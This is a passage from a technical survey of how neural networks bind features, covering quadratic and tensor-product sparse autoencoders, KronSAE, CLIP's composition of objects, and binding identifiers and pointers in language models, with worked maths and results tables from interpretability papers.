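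z = (A·red)(A·square) + (B·red)(B·square),

where each bracket is shorthand for the projection of x onto that vector. If the rotated feature vectors are orthogonal and of length one, different latents take these values:

| Latent | Red square and blue circle | Red circle and blue square |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the four projections | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of the four projections squared | 2 | 2 |
| The two products above | 1 | 0 |

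The values stay the same if the two objects exchange slots. Only the products separate the scenes. No linear latent could do so, because the activations for the two possible orders of the first scene sum to A(red + square + blue + circle) + B(red + square + blue + circle), and the second scene gives the same total. Any linear function therefore has the same average over the two orders in both scenes, so no threshold can separate both orders of one scene from both orders of the other. A flat dictionary needs at least two latents here, one for a red square in each slot.

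This is the clearest reason to expect quadratic latents to help with binding, and it may partly explain why the quadratic probe of Huang and colleagues did so much better than the linear one. The required matrix has rank four, well within the range Dooms and colleagues found in their mixtures.

The second row of the table shows that not every mixture will work. A weighted sum of squares of ordinary feature directions contains no products between features, whatever the weights. Squares can produce the product of A·red and A·square only if the shared pool contains a direction such as A(red + square), which is already specific to that combination. If the pool contains pairs lⱼ, rⱼ, as in the trained versions, it needs a pair with A·red on one side and A·square on the other.

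Training might not find such latents either. Four features in two slots produce six cross terms, which all contribute equally to X, but only two of them join attributes of the same object. If colours and shapes vary independently, reconstruction does not favour those two, and a dictionary that can keep less than 2 per cent of the dimensions of X will have to drop many products. Correlations would help, for example if some shapes usually had a particular colour or some scenes contained a single object.

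### Compared with an ordinary composite latent

A quadratic latent that detects red and square together still represents a combination, so it doesn't reduce the number of units required. Eight colours and eight shapes with independent directions have 64 colour-shape products, which are linearly independent matrices. Because mixing is linear, the shared pool needs at least 64 members to produce them all, although only 16 feature vectors are involved. In the fact circuit of *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, where the activation already marks roles, a single latent could represent the joint address as the product of an entity match and a relation match, but every entity-relation pair would still need its own latent. Saving units would require sharing the vectors inside the products, as a tensor decomposition into roles and fillers attempts to do.

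A quadratic latent has a readable internal structure. When a meta-autoencoder splits an ordinary composite latent into red plus square, any binding is left in the remainder. The matrix ½(red·squareᵀ + square·redᵀ) encodes both parts and how they combine, with no such remainder.

The eigenvectors of this matrix are (red + square)/√2 and (red − square)/√2, so a single latent identifies the plane that contains the red and square directions but not the directions themselves. A latent for "red circle" gives another plane, and the two planes intersect in the direction for red, which can therefore be found from the weights alone. Composite latents that overlap in this way would show that the dictionary uses the same direction for red in "red square" and "red circle". With a flat dictionary, the researcher has to discover this.

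Quadratic latents offer limited help with held-out combinations. If a dictionary has no latent for red squares, but a researcher has learned the directions for red and square from its other latents, they can construct the missing matrix by hand and measure how much of it lies in the span of the existing latents. A large share would mean that the code already retains the product, spread over several units. This share should vary little between training runs, because the span is much more stable than the individual latents. Researchers can't construct an ordinary composite direction in the same way, because the part that carries the binding may not be predictable from the attributes.

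A direct test would apply a linear probe to the quadratic code. Such a probe computes Σvᵢzᵢ = xᵀ(ΣvᵢWᵢ)x, which is a quadratic function of the activation. On the images with 18 objects, it could in principle recover information that previously required a quadratic probe on the activation, but no more than an unrestricted quadratic probe could. Dooms and colleagues suggest probing quadratic latents as a next step but do not mention binding. The test would need a control with the same number of random quadratic latents, because much of the gain might come from supplying any products at all.

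Testing whether edits to the code change the model's behaviour is harder. After a swap of the pairing in the code, the decoder returns a matrix X̂ that is generally not the lifted form of any activation. One could patch in the leading eigenvector of X̂, rescaled to the length of the original activation. Its sign would be ambiguous, since x and −x have the same lifted form, but for a small edit one can choose the sign that brings the vector closer to the original activation.

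## Tensor decompositions into roles and fillers

A dictionary would need a separate quadratic latent for every combination unless it stored each colour and each shape once and built the products from them. Paul Smolensky worked out the mathematics for this in 1990, when he proposed how neural networks could represent symbolic structures such as lists and sentences. Researchers have since fitted his formula to trained networks, and in 2026 two of them turned such a fit into a sparse autoencoder.

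### Binding and unbinding

A tensor product representation gives each filler a vector f and each role a vector r. It multiplies every filler by its role and adds up the results:

T = Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ.

For a filler vector f and a role vector r, f ⊗ r is the outer product frᵀ. The table red·squareᵀ + blue·circleᵀ is therefore a tensor product representation in which the shapes are roles and the colours are fillers.

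The sequence 2, 1, 7 can be encoded with the fillers f₂ = (1, 0), f₁ = (0, 1) and f₇ = (1, 1), and the roles (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) for the three positions. The outer products of each filler with its role add up to a table with rows (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). The sequence 2, 7, 1 gives the rows (2, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), so the table preserves the order.

Unbinding recovers the digit in a position by multiplying T by that position's dual vector u, which has an inner product of 1 with its own role and 0 with every other role. The dual vectors here are (1, −1, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and multiplying T by them returns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), which are the vectors for 2, 1 and 7. The role vectors themselves would not work here because the roles for the first two positions overlap. Multiplying T by the first role, (1, 0, 0), gives (1, 1), the vector for 7, instead of the vector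 for 2. Dual vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as roles.

### Tensors and slot matrices

The table T can have far more entries than an activation, so recent work adds a linear map that compresses it:

h = W vec(T) + b,

where vec(T) stacks the columns of T into one long vector. Consider one role with the vector r = (ρ₁, …, ρₚ). Column k of frᵀ is ρₖf. If Wₖ is the block of W that multiplies column k, then

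W vec(frᵀ) = Σₖ ρₖWₖf = Af, where A = Σₖ ρₖWₖ.

The matrix A depends only on the role, so it is a slot matrix. The activation is h = b + Σⱼ Aⱼfⱼ, which is the additive scheme that Wattenberg and Viégas describe. Conversely, any slot matrices A₁, …, Aₙ can be written in tensor form by letting role j be the j-th unit vector and setting Wⱼ = Aⱼ. The two accounts are therefore equivalent for a fixed set of roles, unless the role vectors have fewer dimensions than there are roles. In that case, the slot matrices must be linear combinations of a smaller shared set.

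The filler vectors can be equally unconstrained. If the m filler vectors are linearly independent, and so are the n role vectors, then their mn tensor products are also linearly independent, and W can map each product to any vector. The formula then allows an unrelated direction for every filler in every role, as a flat dictionary of role-specific latents does. It doesn't imply that roles share their fillers unless something forces the filler vectors into fewer than m dimensions.

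### Fits to trained networks

A Tensor Product Encoder is a small model based on this formula. It takes a list of filler-role pairs and outputs W vec(T) + b. Training adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b to bring the output as close as possible to a frozen network's activation. McCoy and others introduced the method in 2019 to study recurrent networks, and Soulos and others showed in 2020 that the encoder could learn the roles by itself. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history and extends the method to transformers.

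The first experiments used networks that copy, reverse or interleave short lists of letters. Each encoder was tested by passing its output to the network's own decoder and counting how often the decoder still produced the correct list. When each letter's role combined its position from the left with its position from the right, average accuracy was at least 97.3 per cent for each of the twelve combinations of architecture and task. When all letters had the same role, which reduces the input to an unordered collection, accuracy was poor except on a sorting task, where input order is irrelevant and a single role worked well. The 21 two-sided positions did better than 729 roles defined by a letter's neighbours, so extra parameters do not explain their success.

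Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, fitted encoders to recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. The decoders got 99.97 per cent of sequences right when given the encoder's output instead of the real state, and the encoders explained 94 per cent of the variance (R² = 0.94). They also used sentences such as "the linguist will see the student", with 77 occupations and five verbs. R² was between 0.90 and 0.94 for three embedding models, which turn a whole sentence into one vector. It was between 0.64 and 0.74 for three language models, using final-layer activations at the full stop.

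These fits are weaker evidence for shared parts than they appear. The filler vectors had at least 128 dimensions for 82 words, and the role vectors had four dimensions for three roles. The encoder could therefore give "linguist as subject" and "linguist as object" unrelated directions. A good fit shows that the activation is close to a sum with one term for each filler-role pair, but those terms could be unrelated to one another.

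The tensor approximations' modest fit to language model activations may matter less for word order than it appears to. Zhang and McCoy point out that the models weren't trained to summarize a sentence in the activation at its full stop, so that activation may contain much other information. McCoy and colleagues trained separate decoders to recover sentences from the full stops of seven language models. On simple subject-verb-object sentences, the decoders made no errors with either the real activations or the tensor approximations. On sentences with more varied grammar, they were often much more accurate with the approximations than with the real activations.

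### Editing a role

Zhang and McCoy also used their encoders to edit activations in language models. The prompt "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the" should continue with "actor". Patching in an activation from the same prompt with "linguist" in place of "actor" can change the answer to "linguist". Zhang and McCoy constructed this patch without running the model on the second prompt, by adding W((f_linguist − f_actor) ⊗ r_subject) to the activation from the first. Across layers and token positions, the effects of the constructed patches correlated with those of real patches at r = 0.9998 or higher in all three language models.

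This is a demanding test of the encoder, but it does not isolate binding, because the edit changes which words are present. Replacing "actor" with "linguist" without regard to role might have had the same effect. In a clearer example, McCoy and colleagues edited the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" by moving "clever" from subject adjective to object adjective. The model then behaved as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". Both sentences contain the same words, so the edit changed only how words were paired with roles.

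### Roles chosen by hand

In both 2026 papers, the researchers specified the roles themselves so that they could study how networks represent structure without also having to discover which structure is there. Their results therefore depend on how well they guessed the roles.

When sentences follow a fixed template, it is easy to guess a set of roles that fits, but the result is ambiguous. In sentences built like "the linguist will see the student", the subject is always the second word, so an encoder cannot show whether the network marks grammatical role or position. McCoy and colleagues separated the two by using sentences of varying structure. They found that positions counted from both ends of the sentence fitted the network's representations at the full stops substantially better than grammatical roles did. A latent labelled "linguist as subject" might therefore represent "linguist as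 second word", in which case it would not carry over to a passive sentence.

A rich set of roles can also fit a network that uses a simpler set. If a network only uses positions from the left, an encoder with two-sided positions can fit it perfectly by giving the same vector to all roles with the same left position. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude only that some tensor structure fits, not that they have found the simplest one. This matters for a dictionary because each unnecessary role adds another copy of every filler.

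### Pairs withheld from the encoder

Held-out combinations test whether roles share their fillers, because an encoder that used an unrelated direction for every role-filler pair would have no basis for predicting the direction of a missing pair. In their Appendix J, Zhang and McCoy withheld one number at each position, such as 2 in first place and 7 in second, trained new encoders, and tested them on sequences that each contained at least one missing pair. The simple recurrent networks still produced every sequence correctly from the encoder's output, and the two gated designs got between 82.3 and 96.3 per cent right. If a sequence counts as correct only when all six numbers are correct, as in the main experiment, an encoder without a usable vector for the missing pair would have scored close to zero.

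For the embedding models, they withheld seven nouns as subjects and seven others as objects. Average R² was 0.951 on sentences with a withheld noun-role pair, compared with 0.973 on ordinary test sentences. Without a vector for the withheld noun, the encoders would have missed all the variance due to that noun, so the small drop suggests that they predicted most of it from the noun's other role. McCoy and colleagues report similar success for "scientist" as a subject when training had included the word only in other roles.

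This result is good evidence for reusable fillers and, unlike the fits, it is also evidence against a list of unrelated role-specific directions. The formula alone leaves the missing pair undetermined, so the training process must have favoured filler vectors that share dimensions. However, Zhang and McCoy withheld the pairs only from the encoder. The frozen number networks had been trained on all of them, so the experiment tests whether the network's existing code is regular, not whether the network could handle a pair absent from its training.

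### An autoencoder made from shared parts

Zhang and McCoy then converted each encoder for sentences into a sparse autoencoder. The latent for "linguist as subject" gets its value in three steps:

1. Undo the compression to estimate the table, vec(T̂) = W⁺(h − b), where W⁺ is a regularised pseudoinverse of W.
2. Unbind the subject by multiplying T̂ by the subject's dual vector u.
3. Take the inner product of the result with the filler vector for "linguist", and replace negative values with zero.

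Every step before the final cut-off is linear, so the steps combine into a single encoder row, (W⁺)ᵀ(u ⊗ f), with a matching offset. The rows for all filler-role pairs form the encoder matrix, and its pseudoinverse is the decoder. The result has the form of an ordinary sparse autoencoder with role-specific latents, except that "linguist as subject" and "linguist as object" share a filler vector, and all subject latents share a dual vector. T̂u corresponds to the content of a slot block, but the shared filler vectors link the slots, which separate blocks do not do.

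Zhang and McCoy compared this dictionary with an unsupervised TopK autoencoder and with a supervised one that has one latent assigned to each filler-role pair. They scored each latent's quality as the probability that it is more active on a sentence with its assigned pair than on one without it.

| Model | TopK | Supervised | Constructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 72.5% | 99.99% | 99.8% |
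| EmbeddingGemma | 92.6% | 97.3% | 99.98% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 80.8% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.1% | 99.8% | 94.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 94.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97.9% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

The constructed dictionary beats TopK on all six models but beats the supervised dictionary on only three. Like the supervised dictionary, it gets its labels from the researcher, in this case through the list of filler-role pairs, so the labels may explain its whole advantage over TopK. The comparison also puts TopK at a disadvantage because its score is an average over between 1,024 and 4,096 latents, most of which have no corresponding pair, while the other dictionaries have exactly 159 latents.

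The score also barely measures binding. A latent that responds to "actor" in either role would score about 99.4 per cent as a detector of "actor as subject", although it cannot distinguish the actor who sees the chef from the actor whom the chef sees. It scores this high because only one in 77 of the sentences without an actor as subject has an actor as object, and ties count half.

Better evidence comes from linear probes that Zhang and McCoy constructed in the same way, whose scores are essentially the latents' values before the cut-off. On the embedding models, these probes identified the subject with 90 to 100 per cent accuracy and the object with 92 to 100 per cent. A probe that ignored roles would confuse the two about half the time. Probes trained on the activation itself recovered 96 per cent or more, so the constructed latents preserve the binding almost as well as the activation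 does.

For Qwen3-8B, the constructed autoencoder has an R² of 0.99, while the encoder behind it has an R² of only 0.71. The autoencoder can do better because it sets each latent's strength using the activation itself, whereas the encoder's only input is which words are present. The higher figure shows that the 159 directions span most of the variance, but not that the words and roles account for it. The construction also doesn't limit how many latents are active, so the code may not be sparse.

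Undoing the compression can also fail. For the number sequences, T has 4,096 entries but the state of a simple recurrent network has only 256, so most tables can't be recovered. The method often works anyway, probably because there are only 120 possible pairs of a number and a position. But in a gated network that reverses sequences, the constructed probe identified the first number only 57 per cent of the time, and a trained probe 59 per cent. The same network's decoder still produced almost perfect output from the encoder's vectors. A dictionary with good directions can therefore still need a nonlinear encoder, as in the small example from Barin-Pacela and colleagues. A natural next test would be sparse inference with the constructed directions.

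### Counting parts and latents

Representing each complete sentence with its own composite latent would require 77 × 5 × 77 = 29,645 latents. Role-specific latents number 159, with 77 for subjects, 77 for objects and 5 for verbs. Sharing fillers across roles reduces this to 82 filler vectors and three role vectors.

| Code | General size for m fillers and n roles | Template sentences |
|---|---|---|
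| One composite latent per complete structure | Up to mⁿ | 29,645 |
| One role-specific latent per filler-role pair | Up to mn | 159 |
| Separate filler and role vectors | m + n | 85 |

Most of the saving comes from replacing composite latents with role-specific ones, which is possible in a flat dictionary. Sharing parts saves little more here, and counting vectors exaggerates that extra saving because it leaves out W, which also has to be stored. With 128 dimensions for fillers and four for roles, W has 512 columns, each as long as a decoder direction. The shared parts therefore take up more than three times as much space as the 159 directions they generate.

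Sharing saves many parameters when there are many fillers. With 50,000 words, 20 roles and activations of 4,096 dimensions, storing a separate direction for each word in each role takes about 4.1 billion numbers. If 128 dimensions are enough for the fillers, the shared version needs about 17 million. Adding a word then requires only one new filler vector, which determines the word's latents for all 20 roles.

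The coloured shapes suit this decomposition less well, because the roles are no longer few and fixed. If shapes act as roles for colours, each shape has its own slot matrix, and the role-specific latents are the same as the composite latents. These latents are built from fewer vectors, but a dictionary with one latent per colour-shape pair is as long as before. A shorter dictionary would need separate latents for colour and shape, and then some other way to track which colour goes with which shape.

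### KronSAE

An autoencoder can also learn products without being told the roles. Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, present a design called KronSAE, which divides the dictionary into groups called heads. Each head computes m "base" values pᵢ and n "extension" values qⱼ from the activation. It then forms a latent for every pair,

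zᵢⱼ = √(pᵢqⱼ) if both are positive, and 0 otherwise.

For example, p = 4 and q = 1 give a latent of 2. If either is absent, the latent is 0, as with a logical "and". A TopK step then keeps the strongest latents across all heads. With four bases and four extensions, eight encoder rows produce 16 latents. At that ratio, a dictionary of 16,384 latents needs 8,192 rows.

In tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, KronSAE could cut the encoder's computation by more than 40 per cent while explained variance fell by less than 1 per cent. It also tended to reduce absorption, the failure in which a specific latent replaces a general one. Features that were correlated in a standard autoencoder tended to end up in the same head.

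The factors do not look like roles and fillers. In Kurochkin and colleagues' examples, one base responds to the suffix "-like", to geographical directions and to spiritual concepts. Its extensions select among these meanings, so one combination represents directions and another represents spirituality. In a different head, a base for decimal digits and proper nouns combines with an extension for hierarchies and geography to give a latent for Illinois. The factors are generally harder to interpret than the latents they produce. Kurochkin and colleagues did not test whether the factors align with roles, but their examples suggest that the factors are compact codes for selecting latents rather than reusable parts of meaning.

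A single head also cannot represent two bound pairs at once. If its bases are red and blue and its extensions square and circle, a scene with a red square and a blue circle activates all four latents, the same problem that PolySAE has. The TopK step can't repair this, because

z(red, square) · z(blue, circle) = z(red, circle) · z(blue, square).

The two correct latents therefore cannot both be stronger than the two wrong ones, and TopK can select exactly the correct pair only if all four are tied. Using different heads for different objects would solve the problem if the network marks the objects with slot matrices and training produces that arrangement.

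If red and square are separate factors of one head, the latent for their combination can activate on a red square even if training included none. But each latent has its own decoder direction, which training would not have adjusted for this combination. That direction would still have its initial value, the normalised sum of the two factors' encoder rows, which contains no information about binding.

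### Whether the network has parts to share

A factored dictionary can help only if the network builds its combinations systematically. CLIP, which represents images and captions as vectors and compares them, does not seem to do this. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) estimated a vector for each object, such as a red cube, by averaging over scenes that contain it. Sums of these vectors explained 90 per cent of the variance in the vectors for two-object captions and 75 per cent for images. Replacing one object's vector with another's also produced a vector close to that of the edited scene.

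The object vectors contained more than the sum of their attributes. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted the average vectors for all the attributes in a caption, a probe's accuracy fell from 100 to 6 per cent for individual attributes, but only from 100 to 99 per cent for objects. This supports the expectation that the binding in a composite direction is in what remains after subtracting the attributes' additive contributions.

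They then trained small networks to predict CLIP's vectors from lists of attributes, and tested them on objects absent from that training. A probe could still identify the attributes in most of the predicted vectors, but for CLIP's image encoder it never identified more than 20 per cent of the objects. A formula with products of attribute vectors also failed to recover the objects. A list of composite latents may therefore be close to the right description of CLIP, since these methods found no reusable rule.

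Results from DINOv2 are harder to reconcile. The product formula failed there too, although Huang and colleagues found that quadratic probes could use the same component for red across different shapes with little loss in performance. Perhaps the shared structure is enough to identify objects the probe has seen, but makes up too little of the vector to predict the whole vector for new objects.

Models of the same general kind as CLIP can avoid its failure. Uselis and colleagues trained such models on synthetic scenes, and they learned to recognise objects whose combination of attributes was new to them. With 400 possible objects, training had to include about half of them. With 125,000, accuracy rose from below chance to nearly perfect as the share included in training increased from 30 to 40 per cent. Models that generalised better were also easier to describe with products of attribute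 vectors. The best formula multiplied the attributes of both objects together, instead of forming a product for each object and adding the two. This is a problem for dictionaries, because the formula gives every scene its own direction, which no sum of object latents would describe economically.

### The price of a factored code

Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, calculates whether sharing parts makes the code itself worse, using a simple factored code. Each object and each attribute gets a random vector of N entries, each +1 or −1. Multiplying two such vectors entry by entry binds them, and a scene of k objects is the normalised sum of its k products. The entry-by-entry product is the diagonal of the outer product, so the code is a compressed tensor product representation.

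If two objects exchange attributes, k − 2 of the k products stay the same and the two new ones are nearly orthogonal to the old. The cosine similarity of the two scenes is therefore about (k − 2)/k, which leaves a margin of 2/k to tell them apart. Simulations with N = 4,096 gave margins of 0.9995, 0.4999 and 0.2493 for two, four and eight objects. For M objects and K attributes, the required number of dimensions grows as k² log(MK). Independent random directions for all MK combinations would interfere about as much, so the factored code needs no more dimensions than composite directions do. It is also built from only M + K vectors.

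Making the parts readable reduces the margin. The product of "car" and "red" is nearly orthogonal to "car", so an inner product with "car" does not show whether the scene contains a car. Lo restores this information by adding the object's own vector to each product. Half of each object's squared length then comes from a part that stays the same when objects swap attributes, so the margin falls from 2/k to 1/k.

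Swapped words are harder to detect in nested structures. If each phrase is the normalised sum of b parts, each multiplied by a role vector, exchanging two words D levels down leaves a margin of only 2b^−D, or a quarter for three levels of two-part phrases. The exact formula assumes no interference between vectors, and the proof for finite dimensions has one unproved step, though simulations agree with the result. With 512 dimensions and the noise level Lo measured, a single inner product can resolve two levels of two-part phrases. A network could resolve more levels by unbinding one at a time and replacing each noisy result with the nearest known vector before continuing.

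## Separate components for binding and position

A network can leave fillers unchanged and add a second vector that marks which items go together, whereas a tensor product stores each filler in a form that depends on its role. Wattenberg and Viégas listed such shared identifiers among the ways to store binding. Language models appear to use them, at least for short lists.

### Identifiers added to content

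In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave language models short passages stating, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and then asked which city Bob lives in. The pairings are new in each passage, so the model cannot have them stored in its weights and must represent them in its activations.

Their hypothesis is that the model assigns an abstract identifier k to each pair and adds a vector for it to both tokens:

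Z(entity) = f_E(entity) + b_E(k) and Z(attribute) = f_A(attribute) + b_A(k).

The f vectors represent content and the b vectors represent only the identifier. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the attribute with Bob's identifier. The two tokens share the identifier k, but b_E(k) and b_A(k) need not be the same vector, as long as the model can detect that they correspond.

Feng and Steinhardt tested two consequences of this hypothesis on LLaMA-30b. They call the first factorizability. If a country's activation contains only its content and its identifier, replacing it with the activation of a country from the same place in another passage should make the model connect the original person with the new country. The model did so, and its answers about the other person stayed the same. When they replaced both members of a pair, the model connected the new person with the new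 country. Asked about the person who had been replaced, it gave all candidates roughly equal probabilities.

The second consequence is position independence. These models apply position information inside the attention layers, so an experimenter can change where an activation appears to be without changing the activation. Swapping the apparent positions of the two people barely changed the answers. Moving the countries had a small effect, but it favoured whichever country came later, no matter which person the question was about.

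A more direct test changes only the identifiers. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the difference between the activations of the second and first countries over 500 samples. The content averages out, which leaves Δ_A = b_A(1) − b_A(0). (Only differences are measurable, because adding a constant to every b_A and subtracting it from every f_A would leave the activations unchanged.) Adding Δ_A to the first country's activation and subtracting it from the second's swaps their identifiers. The table shows how often the model still gave the original answer.

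| Intervention | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' identifiers | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the people's identifiers | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same length | 97–98% | 100% |

The score compares the two places in the passage, so guessing would give 50 per cent. A score near zero means the model consistently gave the other person's city. Exchanging both sets of identifiers restores the original answers, which would be hard to explain unless the model used the match between them. The same method worked when the model needed another reasoning step, such as finding the favourite colour of whoever lives in Paris.

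The identifiers also carry over between tasks to some extent. In passages with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt erased the identifiers and inserted differences between identifiers measured on the same task or a different one. Chance accuracy was 33 per cent. Accuracy was 88 per cent with identifiers from the same task, 87 per cent with those from passages that list all the people before the countries, 80 per cent with those from a task about food, 71 per cent with those from one about coloured shapes, and 47 per cent with those from one with long biographies. Mixtures of identifiers also worked as identifiers if the two in use were far enough apart, so the identifiers seem to form a continuous space rather than a fixed list.

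The one clear exception was a fine-tuned model doing a multiple-choice task, in which it had to remember which letter stood for "Positive" and which for "Negative". Replacing only the activations at the end of an option's text changed the letter that the model associated with that text, even though the text and its place in the list were the same in both prompts. Those activations must therefore have contained the letter itself, not just an identifier that matched the letter's. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding.

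### Order as the identifier

Identifiers seem to depend largely on order of mention. If they were arbitrary, a dictionary would have trouble finding them, because no direction would recur from one text to the next. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) used prompts that listed the contents of seven boxes, beginning with sentences such as "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and then asked what one box contained. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, to the activations at the box's name in the question. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, one of these directions tracked the box's place in the list.

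Box Z contained the coffee, but moving the activation one step along this direction made the model answer "stone", the second item. Two steps made it answer "map", the third. Three steps gave "map" again instead of the fourth item, and four gave the fifth. Dai and colleagues explain that these repeats and gaps occur because each place in the list occupies a range of values, so a step of fixed size can stay within a range or jump over one. They found similar directions in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5 and Pythia.

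Order in this sense differs from token position. Adding filler words at the start of a prompt moves every later token but leaves the order of the boxes unchanged, and the direction had almost no correlation with the amount of filler. The result is also compatible with position independence, because each activation already encoded the order when Feng and Steinhardt changed its apparent position.

Another control had a more worrying result. Its prompts said the coffee and Box Z were merely "scattered around", so neither contained the other. The order values of boxes and objects were still strongly correlated, only slightly less than before. Matching order values are therefore not sufficient evidence that two items are bound together. A dictionary that relied on these matches alone would represent the coffee as being in Box Z whether or not the text said it was there.

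Entities usually have several attributes, and a single order value cannot distinguish the city where someone was born from the city where they live now. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) found in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* that a second coordinate distinguishes such attributes. They labelled each attribute in a multi-sentence text with the index of its entity and the index of its relation, both in order of first mention. A regression could then predict both indices using two to five directions in the middle layers of Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B. The attributes form a grid when plotted along the top two directions, with one cell for each combination of entity and relation.

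The grid affects the model's answers. The prompts gave one example of a relation, such as a person and their current city, and asked about the same relation for another person. Moving the example along the relation axis lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the attribute in the next relation. Perturbing the activations within the grid's subspace made the model much less accurate, whereas similar perturbations in a random subspace had little or no effect. The address is factored, like the one in the small fact-lookup transformer, but its parts are indices instead of names.

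### A similarity measure for bound tokens

Exchanging identifiers shows that a model uses them, but not how to read them from a text whose bindings are unknown. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built a reader for Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. It outputs a list of propositions, such as "Carol lives in Italy" and "Samuel works as a cleaner".

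The reader first needs a way to tell whether two tokens match. Feng and colleagues assume that there is a matrix H for which the bilinear form b_E(k)ᵀHb_A(k′), which is linear in each of its two vectors, is large only if k = k′. They estimate H from the model's behaviour as follows.

1. They take a text with two people and two countries, and move the identifiers of the two people to their midpoint, and likewise those of the countries. The model can then only guess who lives where.
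2. They add a vector x to the first person's activation and subtract it from the second person's. They do the same to the two countries with a vector y.
3. They ask about each person, and record the average probability of the right answer as F(x, y).
4. They compute the matrix of second derivatives of F, one derivative with respect to x and one with respect to y, and use it as the estimate of H.

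This works because averaging over the two people cancels the effect of their mean identifier, m. If the people's identifiers are now m + x and m − x, and the countries' are n + y and n − y, the first person's advantage for the right country over the wrong one is 2(m + x)ᵀHy, and the second person's is −2(m − x)ᵀHy. Their average is 2xᵀHy, so for small changes F rises above one half in proportion to xᵀHy, and the second derivative recovers H up to scale.

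Feng and colleagues then factor H as USVᵀ (the singular value decomposition) and keep its 50 strongest dimensions out of 5,120. The similarity of tokens s and t is

d(s, t) = ZₛᵀUS²UᵀZₜ,

which is the inner product of SUᵀZₛ and SUᵀZₜ. The matrix SUᵀ plays the part of A_id in Wattenberg and Viégas's definition of a shared identifier. Like a quadratic latent, this measure multiplies projections of activations, but the two factors come from different tokens.

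The reader also uses four linear probes to check each token for a name, a country, a food or an occupation. For each country, food and occupation found, it picks the name with the highest similarity. The probes and H came from simple templates, and the tests included short stories with the same facts and Spanish translations of those stories. Each text has six propositions, three about each of two people. Exact match is the share of texts for which the reader outputs all six propositions and no others. The Jaccard index, in brackets, is the number of correct propositions in the output divided by the number that appear in either the output or the right answer.

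| Method | Templates | Stories | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 100% (1.00) | 93% (0.98) | 40% (0.78) |
| Propositional probes | 97% (0.99) | 55% (0.90) | 26% (0.78) |
| Same probes with a random 50-dimensional subspace | 0% (0.33) | 0% (0.32) | 0% (0.29) |

The last row separates binding from content. A reader that finds all the words but attaches both countries, both foods and both occupations to the same person gets three of six propositions right. Its output and the right answer contain nine different propositions in total, so the Jaccard index is 3/9, or 0.33. The random subspace scores almost exactly this on templates, so the rise from 0.33 to 0.99 is due to the binding subspace.

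The low exact-match scores on stories and Spanish texts are mostly due to the content probes. On stories, these probes found the right names in 99 per cent of texts, the right foods in 85 per cent, the right countries in 92 per cent and the right occupations in 88 per cent. If their errors were independent, perfect binding would give an exact match of about 68 per cent; the observed score was 55 per cent. For Spanish texts, the same calculation gives 35 per cent, and the observed score was 26 per cent.

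Other results suggest that the subspace captures more than order of mention. It grouped tokens correctly in "Greg and Laura live in Peru and Italy respectively", where both pairs share a sentence. It also matched "the former" and "the latter" to the right people, whichever phrase came first. However, the similarity measure was partly sensitive to unusual word order and failed when one pair was nested inside another. With three people in the text, the measure did not clearly separate the second from the third. Exchanging the contents of the subspace between those two people still swapped their countries, so the subspace did distinguish them, and the measure was probably also affected by something else.

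The probes can also be right when the model's answer is wrong. When the model was instructed to always answer the opposite, its exact match on templates fell to 7 per cent, while the probes stayed at 98 per cent.

### Retrieval by position, word and pointer

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes a general pattern, called a lookback, by which a model uses these tags to retrieve an answer. The model creates a reference, such as "first character", at an early token. It places one copy, the address, next to information it will need later, and another, the pointer, at the token where it will need that information. When the pointer matches the address, an attention head brings the information forward. In this account, the references are order identifiers in a low-rank subspace, as in the earlier work by Dai and colleagues.

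Most of the evidence for retrieval by order came from short lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups and compared three kinds of pointer:

- A positional pointer refers to the group's place in the list, such as "the second group".
- A lexical pointer refers to the word in the question. If the question is about Ann, the model looks for the group that contains Ann.
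- A reflexive pointer refers directly to the answer's own token.

The reflexive pointer is useful because attention only runs backwards. In "Tim loves tea", the token "Tim" comes before "tea" and cannot contain information about it, so the model cannot answer "Who loves tea?" by looking for a token marked "tea". Instead, it can copy the pointer from "Tim" to "tea", retrieve it when the question mentions tea, and follow it back to "Tim".

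To separate the three kinds of pointer, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the model on two prompts, designed so that each kind would lead to a different answer. They then copied the activation at the last token from the second run into the first.

| Place in the list | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
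| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

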